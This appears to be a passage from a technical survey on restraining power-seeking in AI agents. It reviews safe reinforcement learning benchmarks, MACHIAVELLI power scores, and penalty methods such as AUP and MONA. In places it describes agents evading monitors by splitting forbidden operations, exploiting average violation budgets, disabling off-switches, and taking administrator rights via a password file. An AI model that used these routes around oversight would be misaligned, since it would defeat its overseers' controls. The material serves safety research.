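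Many violations can be handled without switching to the fallback. Zheng and colleagues suggest rejecting or modifying individual actions when the problem is local and handing over control only for more serious failures. On the server, the monitor could refuse a single administrator login and let the agent continue from its own account, suspending the agent only if it keeps looking for other ways to get administrator access. The agent would spend less time suspended, and fewer tasks would stop halfway.

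Hamilton and colleagues recommend training the agent to avoid interventions. This is riskier for software agents than for their spacecraft, which could avoid the penalty for interventions only by flying more safely. A software agent might also avoid it by splitting a forbidden operation into steps that the monitor doesn't recognise.

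## Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

Safe reinforcement learning builds the limit into training, whereas filters and monitors correct an agent from outside. The agent learns to maximize its total reward, or return, without breaking a rule too often. Since 2019, researchers have published return and rule-breaking side by side on shared tasks. These results need careful interpretation because the gap between a restricted agent and an unrestricted one often has more to do with training than with the rule.

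### Return, violations and a budget

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, set the pattern for later benchmarks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its 18 constrained tasks. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box around, and the layout changes at random with every episode. The robot is a simple point, a wheeled car or a four-legged machine called Doggo. The things it has to avoid include hazards (circles on the floor), fragile vases and gremlins (moving objects).

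At every step the simulator outputs a reward for progress and a "cost", which is 1 if the robot did something unsafe in that step and 0 otherwise. The total of this cost over an episode is called the "violation score" here, to avoid confusion with capability cost. Ray and colleagues set a budget of 25 for the average violation score in episodes of 1,000 steps, and later benchmarks have kept it. The agent must maximise its average return while keeping the average violation score $J_c$ within the budget $d$, which is the constrained MDP described earlier, without discounting. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that meets it, regardless of return.

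*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on newer software and extended it with additions including velocity tasks, in which a robot earns reward by running forward but has to stay under a speed limit.

### Training against the budget

Lagrangian methods put a penalty λ on each violation, like the earlier penalty for taking administrator rights, and adjust the policy and λ in turn to find the right penalty. After each batch of experience, λ changes by $\eta\,(J_c - d)$, where η is a small step size, but never falls below zero. With η = 0.01 and d = 25, a violation score of 65 raises λ by 0.4 per update. PPO-Lagrangian applies this method to PPO.

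The penalty weight λ lags behind the agent's behaviour. By the time the violation score has dropped to 25, λ may be too high, so the agent becomes too cautious, λ falls, and the violations return. Ji and colleagues saw these swings in both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but more clearly in PPO-Lagrangian. A variant that adjusts λ with a PID controller, which also responds to how fast the score is changing, swung less.

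Constrained policy optimization (CPO) has no slowly adjusting price. As Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, set it out, each update from the current policy $\pi_k$ solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; A_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta \;\text{ and }\; J_c(\pi_k) + A_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the predicted changes in return and violation score from switching to π, and $D$ measures how far the action probabilities shift. The predictions are accurate only near the current policy, so the shift is capped at δ. If the current violation score is 20, an update may raise it by at most a predicted 5.

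In theory, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) should keep the agent within budget throughout training. In Safety Gym it mostly didn't, and Ray and colleagues attribute this to errors in CPO's approximations. They call the result surprising, and one of them, Achiam, was the lead author of the original CPO paper.

### How much return survived

In the 2019 experiments, which used three random seeds per task, PPO-Lagrangian came close to meeting the budget but kept only 24% of unconstrained PPO's return on average across the 18 tasks. CPO kept 78%, but it still exceeded the budget by 59% as much as PPO did. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% on the easier tasks and 13% on those with denser hazards. With Doggo, it kept none of the return, although PPO had learned to walk.

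Ji and colleagues report return as a share of PPO's return, and violations as a multiple of the violation budget. The table converts those multiples back into violation scores. A score of 25 or less is within the budget.

| Task | PPO: violation score | PPO-Lagrangian: return kept | PPO-Lagrangian: violation score | CPO: return kept | CPO: violation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point Goal | 48 | 47% | 38 | 78% | 28 |
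| Car Button | 402 | 1% | 12 | 8% | 44 |
| Point Push | 58 | 98% | 33 | 222% | 20 |
| Ant Velocity | 958 | 54% | 6 | 52% | 14 |

Only four of the eight constrained results meet the budget. Neither of the two Point Goal results does, so their percentages don't show how much performance an agent loses by meeting it. The best Point Goal agent that met the budget used the Lagrangian method with TRPO, an older relative of PPO, and kept 72%.

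### Results from 2025 and 2026

*KFCPO* (2025) reports a new method from the CPO family, tested with three seeds on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. On Point Goal, its return was 125% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's and it stayed within the budget, while CPO again went slightly over, at 28. It is hard to say how close this comes to unconstrained performance, because PPO-Lagrangian's results vary between implementations. Ji and colleagues compared two on Point Goal, and one reached 47% of PPO's return while the other reached 66%.

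Milosevic and colleagues slow the agent's use of its budget by penalising any update that would use more than a set fraction of what remains. If the fraction were a tenth and the limit 25, an agent with a violation score of 5 could go to 7 without a penalty, then to 8.8. They reason that an agent that reaches the limit early can settle on a poor policy there. They report higher returns and tighter enforcement than earlier methods of the same type, and conclude that staying within the budget during training needn't lower the final return.

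The largest recent comparison is Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs on graphics processors. They trained each agent for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as Ray and colleagues gave the Point and Car robots, with ten seeds and the usual budget of 25. They tested seven constrained methods, though not CPO. These are some results at the easiest of three difficulty levels, with violation scores in brackets:

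| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Return kept | Best constrained agent within budget | Return kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point Goal | 36.6 (100.4) | 34.3 (24.9) | 94% | PPO-Lagrangian | 94% |
| Point Push | 64.5 (227.7) | 26.6 (17.6) | 41% | FOCOPS, 64.3 (24.4) | 100% |
| Reacher Reach | 205.9 (84.8) | 100.2 (23.9) | 49% | PPO-Sauté, 176.6 (6.2) | 86% |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12.0) | 45% | PPO-Lagrangian | 45% |

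FOCOPS solves much the same problem as CPO with a different method. PPO-Sauté lets the agent observe how much of its budget is left. In Reacher Reach, a robot arm must touch a target without passing over marked areas.

The gap seems to have narrowed in navigation and has nearly closed in Point Goal, but it remains wide where the rule limits speed. Newer algorithms explain only part of the narrowing, since PPO-Lagrangian, from 2019, still has the best result within budget on two of these four tasks. Longer training probably matters at least as much, but the tasks also changed, and Tomilin and colleagues warn that most of their scores aren't comparable with Safety Gymnasium's.

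Picking the best method for each task also makes the field's results look better than they are, because a method that does well on one task can do badly on another. FOCOPS lost almost nothing in Point Push but kept only 4% of PPO's return in Humanoid Velocity. The margin of error on a final score also depends on the number of seeds. Averaged over tasks, it was about 40% of the score with three seeds and 22% with five, which is a reason for caution about every three-seed result above.

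### What the gap is made of

Unconstrained PPO is an awkward baseline because it is doing a different task. Tomilin and colleagues plotted the paths of two agents in Point Goal. PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals in the episode. An agent trained with CRPO, which improves return unless violations exceed a set limit and then works to reduce them, went around most of the hazards and reached 31. In the hardest version of the Circle task, the highest-reward orbit lies outside the permitted area, and PPO stayed out there for the whole episode. An agent that stays inside can't earn as much however long it trains, so the constraint itself almost certainly accounts for part of the gap in reward between PPO and constrained agents.

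Agreement between algorithms also helps show how much of the lost return is due to the constraint itself. In Ant Velocity, seven of Ji and colleagues' eight constrained algorithms kept between 51% and 55% of PPO's return. Such different methods are unlikely to fall short by the same amount, so the speed limit probably caused most of that loss. In Point Push, the same eight kept between 35% and 530%, and the agent at 530% satisfied the constraint. Since adding a constraint can't raise the best possible return, unconstrained PPO must have been far below it, and the comparison is very weak evidence of the rule's effect.

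Some CRAX results isolate the performance lost in training. In the easiest version of Humanoid Height, where a robot must move forward under a low ceiling, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 5,230 with an average violation score of 20.2. That score was within the budget, so the constraint already allowed PPO's behavior. PPO-Lagrangian nevertheless earned only 2,793 and CRPO 1,847. Those losses come from training, either from side effects of the added machinery or from chance differences between random seeds.

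The coin-toss argument from the theory of constrained MDPs can extract more. In the hardest version of Humanoid Velocity, PPO earned 2,583 with a violation score of 606.5. The best agent within budget earned 903, which looks like a loss of 65%. But two other agents in the same table make a better one between them:

| Policy | Return | Violation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRPO | 2,846 | 36.3 |
| PPO with violations subtracted from its reward | 887 | 1.5 |
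| CRPO in 67.5% of episodes, the other in 32.5% | 2,210 | 25.0 |

The mixture meets the average budget and scores only 14% below PPO. The best policy under the rule must score at least as high as the mixture, so imperfect learning accounts for at least 1,307 of the 1,680 points that seemed to be lost to the speed limit.

Tuning can recover a lot of this kind of loss. PPO limits how far each update may move the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened that limit from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's return in Point Push rose from 25.3 to 81.2, still within budget. Unconstrained PPO earned 64.5 with the looser setting, but they didn't tune it in the same way. Only the safe method got the better setting, which is the reverse of a comparison that Hamilton and colleagues criticised.

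A different part of the gap appears when an agent can't measure its own violations precisely. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, trained CPO in thousands of short simulations at once. Their method adds a safety margin to the estimated violation score and requires the sum to stay below 25. The main part of the margin is

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2S^2\log(2/\delta)}{E}} + \frac{7R\log(2/\delta)}{3(E-1)}$$

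where $E$ is the number of simulations, $S^2$ the variance of the estimates, $R$ their largest possible value and δ the accepted chance of error. Four times as many simulations halve the first term and cut the second to about a quarter. With eight seeds per setting, the results were as follows.

| Task and number of simulations | No margin: return (violation score) | With margin: return (violation score) | Return lost |
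| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point Goal, 2,000 | 14.6 (27.1) | 7.6 (13.9) | 48% |
| Point Goal, 8,000 | 21.2 (27.0) | 18.8 (21.2) | 11% |
| Car Goal, 2,000 | 25.1 (28.6) | 18.5 (14.4) | 26% |
| Car Goal, 8,000 | 32.2 (26.5) | 29.6 (21.1) | 8% |

Without the margin, the agents went slightly over budget. With the margin and only 2,000 simulations, they used little more than half of the budget, which is a conservatism cost. More data removed most of this cost. A small part of the remaining loss comes from bringing the agents back under the budget of 25. Lim and Yoo didn't train an unconstrained agent, so their results can't be used to measure the whole capability cost.

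Changing the budget is the most direct way to see the constraint cost. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Return fell as the budget shrank in every task, and going from 25 to 15 lost substantially more than going from 25 to 35 gained. The theory predicts this shape for the best possible policies, but the experiment measured trained policies, and a tight budget may also make learning harder. Training for longer at each budget would help separate the constraint cost from this learning difficulty, because any return gained through more training was never part of the constraint cost. In a small example of this, the CPO agent trained by Oh and colleagues caught up in the Goal task only when they let it train much longer.

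The order of training matters too. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents first without a rule and then under one, keeping the total number of steps the same. On one walking task, these agents did better than agents trained under the rule from the start, which were too cautious to use their budget. On Reacher Reach, most of the agents that started without the rule ended up over budget.

### What an average budget permits

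A budget on average violations doesn't limit any single episode. In Safety Gym, an episode has 1,000 steps and the violation score can rise by at most 1 per step, so an agent could spend one episode in 40 entirely inside a hazard, commit no violations in the other 39, and meet the budget exactly. Similarly, in two thirds of its episodes, the mixture in Humanoid Velocity runs a policy that averages 36.3 violations.

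Even in the easiest version of that task, an agent could stay within the violation limit and still commit severe violations in occasional episodes. PPO-Lagrangian's average violation score there is 12, which is 13 below the limit of 25. An agent could follow its policy but switch to the unconstrained one, which scores 1,153, about once in every 88 episodes. This would raise its average to 25 and slightly increase its return. An agent that maximises return has a reason to do this unless it finds a better use for the remaining 13.

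Ray and colleagues mention stricter limits. A designer can limit the probability that the violation score passes some threshold, or limit the average score over only the worst few per cent of episodes. Both leave less room for disasters but don't rule them out. Oh and colleagues use filters to enforce the strictest limit, equivalent to a violation budget of zero.

None of the eight algorithms in CRAX averaged zero violations on any task at any difficulty level, so even those that easily met the budget would fail a zero-violation rule. Tightening the budget can also only increase the performance lost to the constraint, so an agent that loses 20% under a zero-violation rule may have learned better than one that loses 10% under a budget that allows some violations. When a filtered agent with no violations matches a CPO agent with a budget, as in Oh and colleagues' Goal task, the filtered agent's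 result is more impressive.

### From hazards to power

The case for a budget of zero is stronger for power-seeking than for the violations in these benchmarks, because gains of power can last. A robot that strays into a hazard for one step can leave it, and the benchmark resets everything at the end of the episode. But a server agent that logs in as administrator once may still have those rights an hour later, or may have used them to create another account.

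The benchmarks also make violations unusually easy to learn about. The robots' sensors detect hazards directly, with a separate channel for each kind of object, and the simulator labels every unsafe step during training. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents camera images instead, returns fell and the budget became harder to meet. On five of the eight tasks, no agent learned anything useful from images, with or without a rule. A server has no comparable sensor for power, and a configuration file containing a password looks much like any other. As with safety filters, someone first has to define what counts as a violation.

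Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained training only moves the problem from writing a good reward to writing a good cost function. They answer that prohibitions should be easier to reuse than goals, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. A rule against using other people's passwords has the same advantage. They also point out that agents trained with standard constrained methods have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. An agent learning not to take administrator rights would therefore have to practise on a server where taking them does no harm.

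The percentages themselves carry over least, because few of these tasks offer anything like a lasting resource. A robot saves only a moment each time it drives through a hazard, whereas administrator rights can keep helping an agent after a single violation. If one login helped the server agent with ten reports instead of one, both the gain from that violation and the return lost to a ban would be roughly ten times as large.

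## Text games that score power-seeking directly

Unlike the robot benchmarks, MACHIAVELLI gives agents resources worth keeping, such as money and influence. Pan, Chan and colleagues released it in 2023 as a collection of interactive stories in which characters can also hurt or help people. It scores how well an agent plays and how much power its character exercises, so researchers can see how a limit affects both in the same playthrough.

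### How the games score power

The benchmark contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the agent reads text and picks from a list of actions. Its reward is the points it earns for achievements, which unlock at certain moments in the story. Language models annotated each scene to record what the character's actions did, and these annotations correlate well with labels written by people.

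Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, give the formula for power. It adds up physical impact, economic impact, social influence and effects on well-being:

$$\text{Power}(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(E_{\text{physical}} + E_{\text{economic}} + E_{\text{social}} + E_{\text{well-being}}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of playthroughs under the policy π, and each $E$ is the sum of one kind of effect over all scenes in playthrough $i$. The published score is a percentage of a random agent's score, so random play scores 100. Points are given as a percentage of the total available in the game.

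A power score of 100 doesn't mean the agent avoids power, because a character who acts at random still gets into fights and earns money.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues had already restrained agents in text games in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021). They annotated 25 text adventures for morality and guided agents with an "artificial conscience", a model with some knowledge of everyday morality. They reported that agents behaved more morally "without sacrificing performance".

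Pan and colleagues (2023) extended this work to power. Agents trained to maximise points scored well but were less moral and more power-seeking than agents that played at random. Language models that had never practised the games scored more points and behaved better than the random agents. Pan and colleagues picked the 30 test games behind these results because points and harm tended to go together in them, so a limit on power will probably reduce performance more in these games than in the collection as a whole.

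### Two limits on the same kind of agent

Mujtaba and colleagues used ten of the 30 test games, chosen to cover many kinds of annotated behaviour. For each game they trained a reinforcement learning agent for 50,000 steps to maximise points. The agent learns a value $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the points it will earn after taking action $a$ in scene $s$.

They compared this agent with one trained under Pan and colleagues' artificial conscience. A language model rates every action for immorality, harm to others' well-being and power, and an action with a rating above a threshold γ loses value during training:

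$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{harmful}}(s,a) > \gamma]$$

Suppose threatening a guard has a value of 3.0 and bribing the guard has a value of 2.4. If the conscience flags only the threat and λ is 1, the threat drops to 2.0 and the agent pays the bribe. If the threat had been worth 5, the agent would still have made it. (The next section covers penalties on attainable utility, which don't rely on a model's rating of the text.)

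Their own method, *test-time policy shaping*, leaves training alone and changes the agent's choices during play. A separate classifier for each attribute, such as economic power or deception, turns its ratings of the available actions into probabilities that favour actions without that attribute. The shaped policy mixes these with the agent's own probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attribute}}(a)$$

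If the agent would threaten the guard with probability 0.9 and the classifier's value for that action is 0.1, then at half strength (α = 0.5) the agent makes the threat half the time. After meeting ten such guards, it has almost certainly threatened at least one. The method works in the action channel, but it is much weaker than the safety filters described earlier because it doesn't block any actions.

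The table gives the main results. Its last two columns show the points lost as a share of the unrestricted agent's 29.67 points and as a share of its 17.69-point lead over random play.

| Agent | Points | Power | Share of points lost | Share of lead over random play lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | | |
| Unrestricted | 29.67 | 163.67 | | |
| Trained with the conscience | 27.65 | 106.31 | 7% | 11% |
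| Half-strength shaping | 15.6 | 96.4 | 47% | 80% |
| Full-strength shaping | 11.9 | 87.9 | 60% | 100% |

The second measure reflects capability better because, like the chance-adjusted scores in the first section, it excludes what an agent with no skill would score. By that measure, the fully shaped agent kept none of its ability.

The conscience did far better, removing 90% of the unrestricted agent's excess power over random play while giving up 11% of its lead in points. It penalised immorality and harm as well as power, so the 11% loss reflects all three restrictions. Mujtaba and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind per game, so a difference of 2 points over ten games could easily be larger or smaller in a repeat.

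### Why shaping lost so many points

The result at full strength (α = 1) is weak evidence about the effect of restraint. At that setting, the formula ignores the agent's own preferences, so the classifier alone determines the choice of actions. Because the classifier has no information about which actions earn points, its score should be close to that of random play.

The losses at lower strengths are more interesting, because Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the method in reverse. They steered agents *towards* power and unethical behaviour, mainly to show that shaping could undo the effect of a conscience. Their appendix includes results for the ordinary agent steered in both directions:

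| Strength (α) | Steered away: points | Steered away: power | Steered towards: points | Steered towards: power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 103.1 | 19.3 | 108.8 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 98.9 | 17.1 | 111.1 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 94.8 | 15.6 | 112.8 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 89.9 | 14.4 | 112.9 |

At α = 0.2, the agent lost about 10 points whether it was steered away from these behaviours or towards them. Its power also fell in both cases, from 163.67 to 103.1 when it was steered away and to 108.8 when it was steered towards them. Restraint therefore can't explain most of either drop. The agent was probably playing worse, and an agent that plays these games badly accumulates less power.

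The method's use of the softmax function to convert the agent's learned values into probabilities may be partly responsible. Softmax gives similar probabilities to similar values, so two actions worth 2.0 and 1.5 get probabilities of 62% and 38%. If the unrestricted agent always takes its highest-valued action, this conversion alone would make it choose the lower-valued action 38% of the time. A run that used the softmax with α set to zero would show how many points are lost this way.

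The classifiers find most of the actions that involve power, with recall between 85% and 89%, but they also flag many that don't. The published recall and F1 scores imply that only 30% of the actions flagged for economic power involved it. The figure is 16% for well-being, 15% for social influence and 11% for physical power. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because they consider a missed violation worse than a false alarm. But false alarms can reduce capability by making the agent too cautious, since each one discourages a harmless action that might have earned points.

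The coin-toss argument from the robot benchmarks gives a rough estimate of the unnecessary loss. An agent that played 46% of its games with the conscience policy and the other 54% with full-strength shaping would have an average power of 96.4, the same as with half-strength shaping, but would earn about 19.2 points instead of 15.6. So at least 3.6 of the 14 points lost at half strength weren't needed to reach that level of power.

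The conscience probably did better because the agent trained with it and could look for routes that earned points without triggering the penalty, while shaping gives the agent no chance to adapt. The drone that trained with its safety filter recovered lost performance in much the same way.

### Agents steered on power

Each shaped agent tried to reduce just one of 15 attributes, only four of which are kinds of power. The points in the main table therefore also average over agents steered on other attributes, such as deception and trespassing. By contrast, each shaped score below for a kind of power comes from the agent steered to reduce that kind. The oracle agent chooses actions using the true annotations instead of a classifier.

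| Kind of power | Unrestricted | Conscience | Half-strength shaping | Full-strength shaping | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-being | 164.43 | 104.28 | 102.81 | 89.54 | 64.48 |
| Physical | 173.18 | 108.80 | 97.13 | 89.46 | 55.54 |
| Economic | 150.93 | 112.67 | 91.32 | 91.51 | 38.62 |
| Social | 167.29 | 102.04 | 87.01 | 58.21 | 30.70 |

Shaping worked best on social influence, and increasing it beyond half strength had little further effect on economic power. The gap between full-strength shaping and the oracle shows how much power the classifiers failed to prevent, even when they completely determined the agent's actions.

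Mujtaba and colleagues don't list points separately for the power-steered agents, but points varied little across attributes. At half strength, the standard deviation across the 15 agents was 0.5 points, so none of them can be more than about 2 points from the average of 15.6. An agent steered on power therefore lost between about 41% and 54% of the unrestricted agent's points. The choice of attribute makes little difference here, which again suggests that the method itself causes most of the loss.

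The unrestricted agent's power scores are much less stable. Its physical power averaged 173 across the ten games with a standard deviation of 193, so a few games must have had very high scores. The standard error is about 61, nearly as large as the gap between the agent's average and the random-play score. Shaping reduced most attributes by a statistically significant amount, but not economic power.

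None of these agents shows the best score possible under a cap on power. The oracle minimised the annotated behaviour and ignored the reward, so its 13.1 points are only a lower bound on what a restrained agent could earn. The conscience agent gives a tighter bound, showing that a policy with power of 106.31 can earn at least 27.65 points. The best unrestricted score is also unknown. The unrestricted agent collected under 30% of the available points, though a single playthrough may not be able to reach them all. Without both optima, nobody can say how much of any loss comes from the constraint. In principle, a search through the annotated games for the highest-scoring path under a given cap could answer this.

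### Language models in the same games

Language-model agents have so far shown less conflict between points and power in these games, partly because they haven't played very well. Mujtaba and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023, which earned 12.84 points with a power score of 100.96. Telling it to be moral and not power-hungry lowered these to 12.39 and 99.35. Both versions were close to random play, so they had almost no skill or excess power to lose.

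*Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a small add-on trained to shift a model's internal representations away from immorality and power-seeking. Researchers tested it with two LLaMA 2 chat models on all 30 test games. In the smaller model, the power score fell from 106.2 to 100.0 while reward barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.4. In the larger one, power fell from 105.4 to 99.9 and reward rose from 17.7 to 18.8.

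The models had little excess power to begin with, which may be why restraint did not seem to lower their scores. Pushing the smaller model towards power and immorality lowered its reward to 16.8 and raised its power only to 108.0. If extra power doesn't help a model earn points, limiting its power can't lower its score much. The reinforcement learning agents had practised each game for thousands of steps and were much better at turning power into points, or at least at gaining both together.

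Newer models have higher game scores without much more power. Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* page gives June 2026 results for three models on the 30 test games, without any added limit. Here the game score, which reflects achievements, is also scaled so that random play scores 100.

| Model | Game score | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134.40 | 98.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 121.84 | 101.09 |
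| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.61 | 94.40 |

Sonnet unlocked about a third more achievements than random play, with slightly less power. This is some evidence that moderate success in these games doesn't require unusual power. We can't calculate a capability cost from it, because there is no restricted version of Sonnet to compare it with. On the ten games Mujtaba and colleagues used, their unrestricted agent unlocked about 2.1 times as many achievements as random play, and the conscience agent unlocked about twice as many.

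The test also makes it hard for a language model to plan. *porting machiavelli to inspect* explains that the prompt contains only the current scene, so the model can't remember earlier ones. Each model played each game only once, and if it failed to name a valid action, the program picked one at random. Haiku often started reasoning aloud instead of giving only a number, which may have contributed to its low score. A model that could remember the whole story might find more ways to use power, and then a limit would have more effect.

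### Power that the player is allowed to have

MACHIAVELLI's power labels don't distinguish between authorised and unauthorised power. Annotators judged economic power by the economic impact of a character's actions, and earning an honest salary has an economic impact, as does robbing a bank. Persuading a friend counts as social influence, and healing someone affects their well-being. Some achievements may depend on such actions, so limiting everything the labels cover could reduce performance more than limiting only unauthorised power. A score based on these labels would count even the server agent's repair of the report as an exercise of power.

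Other labels in the benchmark are closer to power-seeking. Trespassing means entering a place without permission, much as the server agent would if it used someone else's password. The unrestricted agent scored 197.31 on trespassing, compared with 102.29 for the agent with the conscience and 93.32 for half-strength shaping. The corresponding scores for stealing were 134.40, 104.89 and 93.28. Scores on both labels varied so much between games that the reductions from shaping weren't statistically significant. An experiment that penalised only trespassing and stealing during training, and reported the points the agent earned, would test a limit on power-seeking more directly.

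The score also measures the effects of a character's actions, which can differ from what the character is able to do afterwards. A character who wins a fight gains physical power in the score even if the victory opens up no new options. Because the score adds up effects over the whole story, longer playthroughs usually score higher, and an agent whose character dies early will look more restrained than one that behaves the same way in every scene but survives longer.

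Any mechanism that has to judge an action before it happens may also have to infer the consequences from incomplete information. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined the labels in 44 tests of AI misbehaviour, including four built from MACHIAVELLI. In all four, the correct label depended on the annotated consequences of an action, which the text of the scene and its options didn't include, so the paper's detector, a model called Jev, had to infer them. On the tests of power-seeking, three of which came from MACHIAVELLI, Jev ranked a bad choice above an acceptable one about 85% of the time. A gate on a server will have the same problem whenever the effect of a command depends on a script or a setting that the gate can't access.

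## Training objectives that make gaining power unprofitable

The artificial conscience in the previous section could deter only actions that its language model labelled as harmful or powerful. Designers can also try to make gaining power unprofitable without identifying the actions that lead to it. They can penalise large changes in what the agent can do, avoid rewarding actions for gains that come later, or keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust.

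### A penalty on changes in ability

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) designed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) for agents whose reward may be wrong. Their paper, *Conservative Agency*, argues that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many other goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the right one, once its designers have corrected the reward.

The designers supply the ordinary reward $R$ and several auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the return the agent could get by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing $R_i$ as well as possible, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

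$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator is the penalty, the total change in these returns compared with doing nothing. The denominator is the scale, which turns the penalty into a proportion so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The weight λ sets how much ordinary reward the agent loses for a given proportional change.

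The AUP penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that has been shut down can't pursue any goal, so avoiding shutdown raises almost every auxiliary return, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize it. Counting gains also connects AUP to power, because the formal definition of power averages the best return over many goals and the penalty tracks a sample of those returns.

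Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small gridworlds where reaching the goal usually earned 1 and ended the episode. The agent can't earn any auxiliary reward after the episode ends, so every $Q_i(s,a)$ for the final move is 0. The penalty then equals the scale it is divided by, and the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing, which is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. If λ is above 1, finishing earns less than the 0 the agent gets by standing still, so it never finishes. This conservatism cost of 100% arises only because the formula counts the end of a completed task as a total loss of ability.

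The first three tests required the agent to avoid wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its own off-switch, respectively. The fourth required it to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back, and the fifth to reach a goal without blocking a moving pallet. An ordinary agent failed the first three. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model got the best outcome in all five.

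In four of these tests, the best outcome included the full reward, so the rule itself took away little or nothing. In the off-switch test, the only one about resisting shutdown, the agent could reach the goal only by disabling the switch. The best outcome there was to earn no reward, so the rule took away all of it.

A simpler AUP agent, which compared actions only one step ahead, failed this test. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent keeps running, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives an auxiliary return of 250. Doing nothing gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, although doing nothing at both steps would lead to shutdown and lose nearly all of the 250. In the experiments, this agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and it then failed to reach the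 goal in every test.

Planning several steps ahead solves the problem because the chance to disable the switch soon runs out. But the password in the server example stays in its file, so the agent can still use it later. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step with administrator rights, and γ is 0.98. Taking the rights now is worth 49 and taking them a step later is worth about 48, so the penalty is only 2% of the scale however far ahead the agent plans. With λ raised to 6.7 to match a repair worth 10, the agent loses 0.14 for taking the rights and gains 1.31 when acting directly works 80% of the time, so AUP would not deter it. The designers could calculate the auxiliary returns as if the file didn't exist, but only if they knew in advance that the password matters.

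### AUP in SafeLife

The gridworlds had only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building gray cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The reward ignores green cells, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them.

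After a period of random exploration, a neural network learned to compress each screen into one number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then trained with PPO while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the result with ordinary PPO.

| Task | Reward | Side effects as a share of PPO's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build gray cells, easy version | Higher than PPO's | 28% |
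| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build gray cells among more green ones | Lower than PPO's | 63% |
| Build gray cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

The AUP agent did worst in the third task, where it earned less reward than PPO and its episodes averaged about 780 steps, against 472 for PPO. In the red-cell task it kept its reward but reduced side effects by only a quarter. A much cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more damage in both tasks, though at a lower reward. In the fourth task, where cells change without the agent's help, an agent trained with that penalty usually earned no reward.

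Small differences in reward here are not very reliable. AUP earned more than PPO on the first task, but in a separate set of runs on that task, AUP at its default settings earned 98% of PPO's return and caused just over half of PPO's side effects. Results also varied with the randomly generated levels.

To explain the higher rewards on some tasks, Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided learning, which would mean that it recovered part of PPO's shortfall. They accept that avoiding side effects may reduce the performance of optimal policies, though not necessarily of learned ones. Too strong a penalty also removed all competence. With a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. (This version of the formula doesn't divide by the scale, so its λ isn't comparable with the gridworlds'.)

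SafeLife is good evidence that a general penalty can work outside toy problems, but its score measures damage to green patterns and doesn't track whether the agent gained any ability. The off-switch gridworld is a closer test of power-seeking, and the agent there gave up all the reward it could have received.

### Training on one step at a time

Gaining power usually pays off later. Reading a password file earns the server agent nothing by itself, but ordinary training reinforces it because of the reward that follows. *Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, breaks this link. An ordinary agent learns to maximise $r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state $s'$. A MONA agent maximises

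$$r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. Reading the file therefore pays only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

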